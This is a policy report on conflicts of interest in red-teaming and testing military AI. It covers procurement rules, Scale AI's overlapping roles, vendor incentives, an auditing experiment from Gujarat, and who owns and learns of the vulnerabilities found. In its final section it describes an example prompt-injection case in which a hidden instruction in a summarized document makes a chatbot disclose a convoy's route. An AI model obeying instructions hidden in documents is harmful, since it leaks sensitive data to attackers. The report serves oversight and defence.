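The government is rewriting the whole FAR, but it has barely changed these rules so far. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, released a new version of Part 9 on August 21, 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Agencies can use the new version through a "deviation", a temporary departure from the official text, until formal rulemaking is complete. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025) shows that subpart 9.5 stayed almost word for word the same, with "must" replacing many uses of "shall". Whether the Defense Department has adopted the new Part 9 is unconfirmed, but adoption would make little difference to an AI tester.

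In December 2022, Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act after a public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. The act ordered the FAR Council to update the definitions of the three types of organizational conflict of interest and to provide guidance and examples, but it set no new standards itself.

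The council missed its deadline and published a proposal, the Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), on January 15, 2025. It would have moved the rules to Part 3, which covers improper business practices. But the overhauled Part 3 does not include the proposal, and "subsequent policy" will deal with the subject, according to a memorandum from the Department of Commerce (2025). The council had also proposed new rules in 2011, which it withdrew in 2021. The 2011 rules would have let agencies accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025).

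*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that formal rulemaking for the overhaul began in June 2026 with four of 12 planned proposed rules. The four include a rule for Part 3 but none for Part 9, and it is unconfirmed whether the Part 3 proposal covers organizational conflicts of interest. No final rule is known to have replaced subpart 9.5, so that subpart remains the main rule for late 2026.

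The Defense Department also has its own supplement to the FAR. In the older notice, the department planned to limit the supplement's conflict rules to major defence programmes once the FAR had broader rules. The supplement's current wording is unconfirmed. If the department carried out that plan, the supplement would add little to the FAR's rules for most AI testing contracts, which are far smaller than major defence programmes.

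### What a contracting officer has to do

A contracting officer, the official who signs a contract for the government, has to deal with conflicts before the award. *Subpart 9.5* sets out the process:

1. The officer looks for possible conflicts as early as possible, with advice from lawyers and technical specialists.
2. If a conflict could be significant, the officer writes an analysis and recommends a solution before inviting bids.
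3. A more senior official approves, changes or rejects the recommendation in writing.
4. The invitation to bid describes the conflict and any limits on the winner's future work.
5. The officer resolves the conflict before awarding the contract.
6. If the officer plans to refuse a company because of a conflict, the company first gets the reasons and a chance to respond.

The officer must "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant conflicts, but the subpart doesn't define those verbs. In the chatbot case, the Army could avoid the conflict by hiring a different company. It could neutralize much of the conflict by having government staff choose the attacks and score the replies, so the company only ran the software. Or it could mitigate the conflict by paying another firm to repeat a sample of the tests.

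Limits on a company's future work need to end on a set date or at a specific event. A date suits AI poorly, because a supplier may replace a model within months or keep adapting the same one for years. An event such as "when the Army retires every version that this company trained" would match the length of the conflict of interest more closely.

The agency can also waive the rules, but the waiver must be in writing, describe the extent of the conflict, and be approved by a senior official. The official has to find that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest, but doesn't have to find that the company will be impartial. An office could therefore justify a waiver by saying that no other company could test a new model within 30 days.

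The process depends heavily on the officer's judgment. Under the rules, officers should avoid unnecessary delays and "excessive documentation", and need to record their reasoning only when a substantive issue exists. This keeps simple purchases quick, but an officer who doesn't recognize fine-tuning as a source of bias may leave no record to check.

### The rule on evaluation services

The rule that seems most relevant to red-teaming covers less than a buyer might expect. It bars a company from winning a contract to evaluate its own "offers for products or services", or a competitor's, without "proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". This clearly applies if the Army is choosing among five chatbots and one of the suppliers offers to test them all.

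The rule on evaluating offers fits poorly if the Army has already bought the chatbot and wants to find its weaknesses, because there is no longer an offer to evaluate. The contracting officer must then rely on the subpart's broader principle of preventing "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment". The subpart says its specific rules and examples don't cover every conflict, so the officer can still act. But a company can dispute a broad principle more easily than a specific ban.

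Another rule bars a company from supplying a system or its major components if the company provides the system's engineering and technical direction without overall responsibility for building it. That work can include writing test requirements and evaluating test data, but it meets the definition only if the company does substantially all of the listed activities, which also include setting specifications and supervising design. A red team that only attacks finished models would normally not be covered.

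### What a firewall can cure

A firewall, in this sense, separates two teams inside a company. The company puts them under different managers, gives them separate files and forbids them to discuss certain work. This can be a good remedy for unequal access to information. If the people who test rival chatbots can't share what they learn with the people who build and price their own company's chatbot, the company gains much less from the tests.

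Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a company that sees other firms' confidential information while advising the government must sign agreements with those firms to protect it and use it only for that work. The contracting officer must obtain copies. In AI testing, these agreements would need to cover successful attacks as well as model weights and training data, since a list of a rival's failures may be more useful than the rival's code.

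A firewall does little to prevent impaired objectivity, because both teams still work for the same owner. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from adapting the Army's models and $500,000 from testing them. Even without access to the other team's files, the testers would know that a damning report could cost their employer 40 times what the test earns. Separate bonuses might reduce the pressure on individual testers, but they wouldn't change the company's financial interest.

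It can't fix biased ground rules either, once the biased requirement is in the invitation to bid. The Army would then have to rewrite the requirement or exclude the company that shaped it.

The people who fine-tuned a model often know where it is weak, but a strict firewall stops the red team from asking them. The Army can get around this by requiring the developers to write down the model's known weaknesses and giving the document to whichever red team it hires.

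### Operational tests of weapons

Stricter rules apply when the military tests a major weapon system under realistic conditions. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars employees of "the contractor for the system being tested" from taking part in the operational test that a major programme must pass before full production. However, employees who would operate, maintain or support the system in combat may do the same job in the test.

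The section also limits whom the director of the Pentagon's operational test office can hire for advice on testing. A company that helped develop, produce or test a system for a military service normally can't advise the director on testing that system. The ban could apply even to an independent red team if it had tested the system for the Army.

The director can waive the ban, but only by stating in writing that "sufficient steps" have ensured the company's impartiality. The department's inspector general then reviews the waiver. This standard is tougher than the FAR's because the waiver must rest on the company's impartiality rather than the government's general interest, and because someone outside the test office reviews it.

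Companies that worked on a system also can't help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance in that system's operational test. The rule exempts companies whose only role was testing for the federal government, so the Army's independent red team could help set the criteria, though it would need a waiver to advise the director.

Most AI testing falls outside these rules. The chatbot isn't a major weapon system, and the contracting office that hires its red team isn't the director. Even for a weapon, an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation doesn't count as the required operational test. The law would bar the maker of an autonomous aircraft from the final flight tests, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the same company from attacking the aircraft's perception model on a computer two years earlier.

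### Keeping the test data independent

A tester without any conflict can still get a misleading result if the developer has already trained on the test data. A model may score well on familiar images without being able to recognize new ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, addresses this by separating four sets of data:

| Data | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
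|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Helps the developer adjust the model's settings | Yes |
| Test | Lets developers and testers measure the finished model consistently | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures how well the model would perform in operations | No |

The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, and it may contain the kinds of errors that occur in the field. Government testers must have access to the developer's training data to check for overlap, so the programme has to secure that access in its contract with the developer.

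Nearly identical images can undermine the test, just as exact duplicates can. A drone filming a parked truck at ten frames a second produces 600 nearly identical images in a minute. Putting the odd-numbered frames in the training set and the even-numbered ones in the independent set would avoid exact duplicates, but the test would be almost worthless. The manual suggests measuring how similar the two sets are, which should expose this problem.

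The manual's ban on shared data also doesn't stop one company from labelling both the training data and the test data, which can hide errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 of which show decoys that the company's labellers mistake for real missile launchers. If the same company labelled the training data, the model may have learned the same mistake. It could score 100% when its true accuracy was 90%, while a better model that recognized every decoy would score only 90%. Having a second company label even a small sample could reveal the problem.

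Courtney points out that the military services use different labelling conventions, so a service that tests another's model on its own data may have to reformat the data first. The company that labelled the training data would already know the right format, so hiring it again will often be tempting.

The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department planned to add both when test methods matured, but whether it has done so is unconfirmed. The 2024 text's rule on independent data therefore wouldn't cover the Army's chatbot, although the Army could put the same requirement in a contract. The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the manual's rule, but not section 4171, which is a statute.

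### Where the rules stop

Under an other transaction agreement, such as Scale AI's with the CDAO, a company has only the conflict-of-interest duties that officials negotiate. Section 4171 and the manual could still apply, because their coverage depends partly on the system being tested, but they cover little of the work that AI security firms do.

An office negotiating an agreement for red-teaming could ask the company to:

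- disclose its past and current work on the model, its training data and competing products
- stay out of tests of any model that it built, fine-tuned or labelled data for
- use what it learns from a test only for that test
- put the same terms in its subcontracts
- give the government the full record of attacks, replies and scores

A company eager for the work would probably accept most of these terms. Adding them later would be harder, once the office depended on the company.

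Subcontracting can hide a conflict of interest even under an ordinary contract. For example, a drone maker might pay a small company to label its training images, and the Army might separately hire that company to red-team the drone's model. The contracting officer should first look for conflicts in government files and public sources, but the labelling work might not appear in either. The simplest remedy is to ask every bidder about its work for other contractors.

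Another weakness is that the subpart's general rules don't mention investors. Microsoft and Booz Allen, whose venture arms back HiddenLayer, both do business with the department. A small stake may put no real pressure on a tester, but an officer can't judge that without knowing the stake's size and whether it comes with a board seat. The 2022 act asked for guidance on contractors' relationships with public, private, domestic and foreign entities, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. That guidance could help here if the FAR Council finishes it.

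The subpart also doesn't cover a test that an AI developer pays for, since the government isn't a party to the contract. It becomes relevant if the evaluator later seeks government work. In one of the FAR's examples, a contractor that helps an agency process licence applications should not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards. By the same reasoning, a company that tests OpenAI's models for the Defense Department should not do paid work for OpenAI at the same time. But applying that rule strictly would exclude many of the evaluators who know the models best.

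### One firm with three jobs

Suppose a firm labels 100,000 drone images for the Army, uses them to fine-tune a model that finds trucks, and then bids to red-team the model. It has an obvious interest in a good result, because a failure could be the fault of its labels or its training. How far the rules restrict it depends on what the Army is buying:

| The red-teaming job | The main rule | Likely result for the firm |
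|---|---|---|
| Attack the finished model, under an ordinary contract | Broad FAR principle on conflicting roles | Exclusion, close supervision or a waiver |
| Compare the model with rivals' before a purchase | FAR rule on evaluating offers | No contract without proper safeguards |
| Take part in the operational test of a major weapon that uses the model | Section 4171 | A ban if the firm is the system's contractor, but less certain if it is a subcontractor |
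| Advise the operational test director on that test | Section 4171 | A ban unless the director signs a waiver |
| Attack the model under an other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiated | Possibly no restriction |

If the firm also helped write the requirements for the red-teaming job, the FAR would normally bar it from competing. An exception covers companies that took part in "development and design work", so that they can supply what they designed. The firm might claim this exception because it helped develop the model. A careful contracting officer would reject the claim because the firm helped develop a model, not a red-teaming service, and the exception wouldn't remove its bias anyway.

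If the manual applies, its data rule also bars the firm, as a developer, from seeing the independent test images. The firm could still attack the model with its own images, but it couldn't run the most important part of the operational evaluation. It shouldn't label the independent images either, since it would then see them and might repeat its earlier mistakes.

The Army could still use the firm's knowledge by paying it to hand over its labelling instructions, training records and a list of known weaknesses, then hiring another company to attack the model. The firm could red-team models it didn't help build, as long as it protected their developers' secrets and didn't sell a competing model. If the deadline were so short that only the firm could do the work, the Army could let it run the attacks but have government staff choose them, keep the records and decide which ones succeeded.

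## Companies that test models they helped build

Scale AI labels images for military vision models, sells software for adapting language models, leads a military planning project and evaluates other companies' models for the government. It is the clearest example of a company that could test its own work for the Defense Department. Whether it has done so is unconfirmed.

### Scale AI's jobs

In February 2024, the CDAO hired Scale for one year to create a framework for testing language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* describes a plan in which military staff would help write prompts and good answers, and reviewers would check them in several rounds. Scale would hold these prompts back from training, use them to test existing models, and write a short "model card" explaining which uses suit each model. Officials wanted to automate much of this so they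 could quickly get a first impression of each new model.

The announcement gave no price, according to Demarest (2024). In 2022, Scale had won a purchase agreement worth nearly $250 million that gave federal agencies access to its technologies.

Scale also helps build military AI. Its Data Engine is a set of tools for building, testing and deploying vision models, and Scale's staff label optical, infrared and radar images for the Data Engine. They also produce "ground truth" for target recognition, the answers that testers use to score a model. Harris says the Data Engine, Donovan and the GenAI Platform (software for adapting and evaluating language models) are available on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, though she doesn't cite any authorizations.

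In March 2025, Scale became the lead contractor for Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project that uses AI agents to help plan operations and simulate war games. The project combines Scale's agents with Microsoft's language models and software from the defence company Anduril. It was planned to go first to the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Scale wouldn't tell The Washington Times (2025) what the contract was worth, and the Defense Innovation Unit didn't reply.

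It is easy to show that Scale both builds and tests AI, but much harder to show that it did both for the same model:

| Work | Scale's role | Evidence that it tested something it helped build |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO framework, 2024 | Wrote tests for language models | Possible, because several model makers were its partners |
| Data Engine | Labels images and sells tools to build and test vision models | One product covers both jobs, but no specific model is known |
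| GenAI Platform | Supplies tools to adapt and evaluate language models | Same, although government staff can run the tests themselves |
| Donovan | Sells a decision-support system | None confirmed |
| Thunderforge | Leads the project | None confirmed |
| DualChem, 2026 | Tested about 30 frontier models on chemistry | Probable for some of the models |

The last entry is the strongest example. Scale AI (2026) says its data "underpins model development at many of the major frontier labs", so it probably helped train some of the 30 models it tested. A small contribution to a model's training might not affect its results on a chemistry test, but readers can't judge that without knowing which developers bought which data.

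### Meta's stake

Meta, which develops its own language models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), put the investment at $14.35 billion and said the deal would substantially expand the companies' business with each other. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, reported no change in the stake as of December 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has other rights, such as access to information or a veto over a sale.

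Meta can't outvote Scale's other shareholders, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, founded Scale and chairs its board. He therefore helps oversee a company that evaluates language models while he works for a company that competes with their makers.

Meta's stake in Scale probably didn't affect the 2024 framework, because the one-year contract for it should have ended before Meta invested. Later work is a greater concern. Exame's *Como Alexandr Wang se tornou bilionário e peça-chave para ascensão da Meta* (2026) reports that Scale's data helps train versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, for national security uses. Scale isn't known to have tested any of these versions for the CDAO, but if it did, it would be judging a model it had helped train for a company that owns nearly half of Scale.

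Other investors could have an interest in the results. Amazon, Nvidia and Cisco have backed Scale, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon and Nvidia are on the Pentagon's list of AI suppliers for classified use, and Cisco sells AI security through its purchase of Robust Intelligence. How much of Scale each still owns is unconfirmed.

Scale has responded to some of these concerns. Jason Droege, its interim chief executive at the time, said Meta had no "preferential access" and would get the same support as other customers, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Paul Vogel, the incoming finance chief, told Estrada that Scale was "model agnostic", so it could work with whichever models a customer used. These answers are relevant to rivals' worries about their secrets, but they don't explain how Scale would stay impartial about a model trained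 on Scale's data. The CDAO is not known to have commented publicly on the overlap.

### How bias can enter a test

Shared data can make a test too easy for some models. Suppose Scale writes a 500-question test, and 100 of the questions closely resemble examples it sold to one developer. That developer's model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others, for a total score of 75%. A rival model that gets 73% of both groups right would score lower overall, even though it did better on the 400 questions that were new to both models. This can happen without anyone copying a question, because the same writers following the same instructions tend to produce similar examples.

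Builders can also test a model with the same assumptions they used to design it. If the engineers who built the Army's logistics chatbot assumed that every stored document was trustworthy, they probably didn't protect the chatbot against hidden instructions in those documents. When they red-team it, they may attack only through the chat window for the same reason. Ten thousand failed attacks would look impressive but wouldn't test the main weakness. A rule against misconduct wouldn't prevent this, because the engineers could be honest.

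A contractor that hopes for future sales may have an incentive to write a lenient report. Under the CDAO agreement, an office that orders an evaluation from Scale one month can order data or software from it the next. An office eager to use a model may prefer a contractor that doesn't delay deployment.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has disclosed a similar pressure. AI companies give it free computing and access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR says it takes no other payment from them. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, and the two companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict.

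This evidence shows that testers have reasons to be biased, but not that any of them has skewed a result. Measuring Scale's bias would require comparing its results with an independent team's on the same models, and no such comparison is public.

### Testers that sell the remedy

Security vendors can profit from alarming test results. In November 2026, CrowdStrike, which sells software to protect AI agents while they run, agreed to buy the testing company Dreadnode. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $95 million. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that Dreadnode's product tries more than 100 known attack methods and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. A customer whose chatbot has 20 "severe" weaknesses is a good sales prospect for CrowdStrike's protection.

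A vendor in this position has little commercial reason to correct false alarms, because doing so would make the protection look less necessary. In the earlier example of an automated judge, false alarms made the reported failure rate almost three times the true one. But a customer that checked the alarms and found most of them false might not buy from the vendor again.

The same vendor may also test whether its remedy works. For example, it might find that 200 of its 1,000 attacks succeed, install its own filter and then find that only ten do, a 95% reduction. But if the vendor designed the filter using the same 1,000 attacks, the filter may do much worse against new ones, perhaps stopping only half of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The buyer could check for this by having another company choose the attacks for the second test.

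HiddenLayer sells both testing and protection, and it will use its $100 million funding round to expand runtime security, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). The company therefore has a growing interest in selling protection, though there is no evidence that it exaggerates what its tests find.

HiddenLayer announced in 2023 that M12, Microsoft's venture fund, had co-led its $50 million funding round and that Booz Allen Ventures had taken part. HiddenLayer could therefore have to test a Microsoft model or a system that Booz Allen helped build. The size of each stake is unconfirmed, but a small one would probably put much less pressure on HiddenLayer than Meta's 49% stake could put on Scale.

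One of HiddenLayer's customers may matter more than either investor. CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026) reports that HiddenLayer's customers include an unnamed frontier-model company with more than 700 million weekly users. The article puts HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, so losing one large customer could hurt the firm. A military office that hires HiddenLayer to test a frontier model could ask whether the model's maker is also a HiddenLayer customer.

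If OpenAI completes its planned purchase of Promptfoo, a model developer would own a testing tool. Promptfoo says a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use its tools, and OpenAI plans to build them into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026). The tools could still be very good at finding faults in OpenAI's agents, but an office that used them to choose between OpenAI and a rival would be relying on a test that OpenAI controlled.

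### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how a tester's incentives affect its reports comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator to test what would happen if the auditors no longer depended on the plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

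The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
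4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the ordinary system paid an average of 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

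Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the ordinary system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit. The colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings were also clustered suspiciously close to the limit:

| Result | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
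| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found. Average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

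In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to more honest auditors joining the new system.

### How far the result carries over

The experiment is strong evidence that skilled testers can give very different reports depending on who chooses, pays and checks them. The closest parallel in AI is a developer hiring an outside evaluator for its own model. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, as the plants did, and can choose another next time.

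The parallel is weaker when the Army hires a red team, because the government already chooses and pays the tester. The remaining conflict of interest comes from the tester's other business, such as Scale's sales of data to model developers. The researchers didn't test a remedy for that.

Pollution readings are also easier to check than a red team's findings. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same place with the same method, usually within a couple of weeks. There is no correct list of weaknesses to compare a red team's findings with. If a second team finds a weakness that the first one missed, the first team may have been biased, less skilled or unlucky. Rewarding testers for matching the second team's results could also discourage them from trying unusual attacks.

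The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they couldn't measure each one's separate effect. They found some evidence, outside the randomized comparison, that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the parts support each other. For instance, if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks some of the readings. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, so similar changes to AI testing might not produce an 80% reduction.

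The lesson about price probably applies best to testing military AI. If an Army office accepts a red-teaming bid far below the cost of skilled work, it is likely to get a test that skips steps, whoever owns the testing company.

### The case for builder-testers

A company that helped build a model may already have the training data, the labelling instructions and records of earlier failures, which an outsider would need weeks to obtain and understand. Scale also has staff who know how to read military radar images, an expertise few independent testers can offer.

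Complete independence may be unrealistic because expertise is scarce. Only a few dozen organizations in the world evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies they assess. If the Army excluded everyone with a connection, it could be left with testers who are impartial but miss the most serious attacks.

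Builders can also test a model throughout development and fix faults while they are still easy to fix. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard called AEF-1.

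These are good reasons to have companies test models they helped build, but not to rely on their tests alone. If Scale reports a serious weakness in a model it helped train, the Army can give the finding extra weight, because Scale had a reason to keep quiet. For the same reason, a clean report from Scale deserves less weight. A company that sells protection has a reason to report weaknesses, so its clean reports are more convincing than its alarming ones.

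### Remedies

The Gujarat system suggests several possible remedies for AI testing, and each works better against some kinds of bias than others:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Testers that win work by being lenient | Needs several qualified testers |
| Government payment | Dependence on the developer's fee | Doesn't affect the tester's other sales |
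| Held-out tests | Shared data | Fails if the tester also sells training data and wrote the questions |
| A second team | Shared assumptions and mild reports | Adds cost and may share the same blind spots |
| Published methods | Hidden choices about attacks, tries and judges | Can help an adversary or a developer prepare |

The Army could fairly easily assign testers at random for ordinary chatbots. It could keep a list of qualified companies, remove those with a stake in the model, and draw one at random. For radar models on a secret network, the list might have only one or two names. The Army might then do better to hire the best tester openly and spend more on checking its work.

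The government normally pays when a military office hires a red team. Government payment would make a bigger difference for frontier models, where developers pay many of the outside evaluators. A fixed fee would work best, because neither the developer nor the tester could then make payment depend on the result.

A neutral party needs to keep the questions for held-out tests. Scale's 2024 plan involved military staff in writing the questions, which would give the test some independence from the company. But Scale would still know the questions, and it sells data to developers. The CDAO could have military staff write a second set of questions, keep it from all contractors, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that did much better on Scale's questions than on the military's, relative to other models, would be worth investigating.

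A second team would be the closest equivalent of the repeated readings in Gujarat, and it could repeat only some of the tests. If a command buys 50 red-teaming reports a year from one company and has another team recheck ten at random, there is about a 69% chance that the second team will recheck at least one of five softened reports. It might still miss the problem, but it would be more likely to find it if it came from a different background and could choose its own attacks.

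Publishing methods is the easiest remedy. The AEF-1 standard includes questions about conflicts of interest and testing conditions, and SecureBio's answers show how little time it had with Astra. A military tester could publish its business ties, the number of tries and the type of judge while keeping the attacks secret. Readers could then decide how much to trust the result, but the tester would still have the same financial interest.

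The Federation of American Scientists memo on benchmarking proposes a larger change, with the department leading its own testing instead of vendors. A technical team inside the CDAO would do the red-teaming, because it knows the missions and the classified threats better than a vendor can. The memo suggests adding $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research, partly to hire specialists.

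This would reduce the department's dependence on companies such as Scale, but the CDAO has orders to get new models into use within 30 days, so its own red team could also feel pressure to pass them. The Pentagon's operational test office, which doesn't buy the systems it oversees, would be a more independent choice for the second team, if it had enough staff.

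## Who owns the vulnerabilities found and who is told

Suppose the Army office hires a company to red-team its logistics chatbot, and the company finds a serious flaw: the chatbot reveals a convoy's route when asked to summarize a document that contains a hidden instruction. The company then tries the same attack, with an invented delivery schedule, on the public language model the chatbot is built on, and it works there too. Similar products built on that model may have the same flaw.

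Even the second test may need the Army's permission. If the tester types the attack into the developer's online service, the developer may keep a record of it and could learn of the attack before anyone has decided to disclose it. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid this by running a private copy.

### Who has a claim to know

| Who | What would permit telling them | What could block it |
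|---|---|---|
| The Army office | The red-teaming contract | Little, though a weak contract may entitle the office only to a summary |
| The model's developer | The Army's consent, ideally given before the test | Classification, a confidentiality clause or a government decision to keep the flaw secret |
| Other US agencies | The Army's rights in the report | The vendor's rights in parts of it, or classification |
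| Allies | An official decision to release the information | Classification and export controls |
| The vendor's commercial customers | The vendor's rights in the technique, and any consent the contract requires | A confidentiality clause, or an agreement with the developer |
| The public | The Army's consent, usually after the developer has had time to respond | Any of these obstacles, and the risk of helping attackers |

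The developer is the most important outsider to tell because it can retrain the model. But the Army and the red team may each assume the other will do so. Sinha and colleagues recommend settling this in the rules of engagement, the document that sets the scope and limits of a test before it starts. The rules would name who tells the developer and when the red team may publish.

Telling one developer about a vulnerability may not be enough. After researchers reported an attack that extracted a language model's training data, OpenAI patched the weakness. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google later released models with the same weakness, and better coordination might have prevented this. The Army's red team could try its attack on several companies' models before deciding whom to tell.

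If an official classifies the finding, the red team can share it only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. The Army could ask for a classified report that includes the convoy schedule and the chatbot's replies, and a second version that describes only the public model and the invented schedule. An official would still have to approve the second version, because the Army's use of that model may itself be sensitive.

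Export controls can restrict sharing military technical information with foreigners, sometimes including a vendor's own foreign employees. An ally that uses the same model might therefore have to wait for an official release of the findings, even if the vendor has an office in that country.

A nondisclosure agreement can also keep information from the Army. Suppose the vendor had tested the public model for its developer a year earlier, under a promise of secrecy, and found the same attack. The vendor might be unable to warn the Army until it found the flaw again in the chatbot. The Army could ask bidders whether any such agreement would limit what they can report.

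### The report, the attack code, the test data and the technique

Ownership of the test data is the easiest to settle. The real schedules and documents belonged to the Army before the test, and the Army would normally control any chatbot replies that repeat them. The invented schedule may belong to the vendor. If the vendor keeps a copy of the Army's model to practise on, it may face new security rules. Ferraro (2026) explains in *CMMC For AI?* that the framework Congress ordered in section 1513 will apply to contractors that store, develop, deploy or host AI for the department. The framework covers model weights as well as code and data.

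Under a typical defence contract, the vendor owns the software and technical data it produces, and the government gets a licence to use them. The licence's scope depends largely on who paid for the development. If the vendor wrote its attack tool with its own money, it can usually stop the Army from giving the code to a rival. The Army has a stronger claim to a report or attack program it paid the vendor to create.

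Small-business research awards generally give the company more protection, even though the government funds the work. The rights that the Air Force got from HiddenLayer's awards are unconfirmed. An office that subscribes to a commercial tool may get only what the vendor's standard licence offers, which could be a score without the attacks used to produce it.

A common middle position is "government purpose rights", which let the government use material and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial work. With these rights in the report and the code, the Army could give both to a company the Navy had hired to test its chatbot, but couldn't let that company sell the code to a bank.

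Congress may make government purpose rights more common. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both chambers' defence bills for fiscal 2027 would make these rights the default under their right-to-repair provisions. The Senate version is narrower and doesn't explain how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers or subcontractors, such as an AI security firm working under a larger contractor. The provisions are designed to help the military repair its equipment, so they may not cover red-team reports at all.

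Other transaction agreements leave these rights to negotiation. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said that protecting government data and intellectual property rights is a challenge when buying AI. An office that wants the attack code can start from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's 2022 table of options.

The general technique is the hardest of the four to own. Copyright can protect the vendor's code and perhaps the wording of a long prompt, but not the idea of hiding an instruction in a document. The vendor can treat the idea as a trade secret, but that protection ends once the idea is public, and it doesn't stop anyone from discovering the technique independently. The Army can restrict what this vendor does with the technique, but a foreign intelligence service could still discover and use it.

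### Whether the vendor may sell the attack

The vendor can probably add the technique to its commercial product if no official has classified it, no contract forbids this use, and the vendor removes everything it learned from the Army. That includes more than the convoy's route. If the attack works best in a document laid out like an Army supply form, a customer could infer from the layout what sort of system the vendor had been testing. If the red team had also tested competing suppliers' chatbots, it would have to protect those suppliers' confidential information too.

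Adding a new attack to a product also reveals the attack to customers. If the vendor has 200 customers and five people at each can read the tool's attack logs, 1,000 people could see the attack. One of them might leak it, or a foreign intelligence service could subscribe through a front company.

If every customer banned vendors from reusing techniques, the Army would get an older, weaker attack library. A reasonable compromise would let the vendor reuse a technique after, say, 90 days, once the Army has checked the wording and the developer has had a chance to respond.

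The vendor could protect its customers sooner by adding a filter that blocks the attack without showing it to them. A skilled customer might still work out the attack by testing the filter, but that takes more effort than reading a log. The vendor would also have a selling point for as long as the flaw remained in the public model. The Army therefore shouldn't let the vendor decide when to tell the developer.

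### How well existing channels fit

The Defense Department's vulnerability disclosure program lets outside researchers report flaws in the department's systems, such as a weakness in a public military website. The Army's red team doesn't need the program, because it already has a contract and someone to report to. The program also isn't designed to handle flaws in a model that a private company owns.

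Defence contractors have to report cyber incidents that affect sensitive military information. An attack that succeeds in an authorized test isn't normally such an incident, since no intruder was involved. That would change if the red team found signs that somebody else had already used the same attack to get in.

The main public record of flaws in ordinary software is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw a common reference number. A CVE record would suit a bug in the program that passes documents to the chatbot, but it suits the model's own behaviour less well because an attack may work only some of the time and the developer may change an online model without giving it a new version number. The catalogue has also had contracting trouble. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026)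 reported a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into law.

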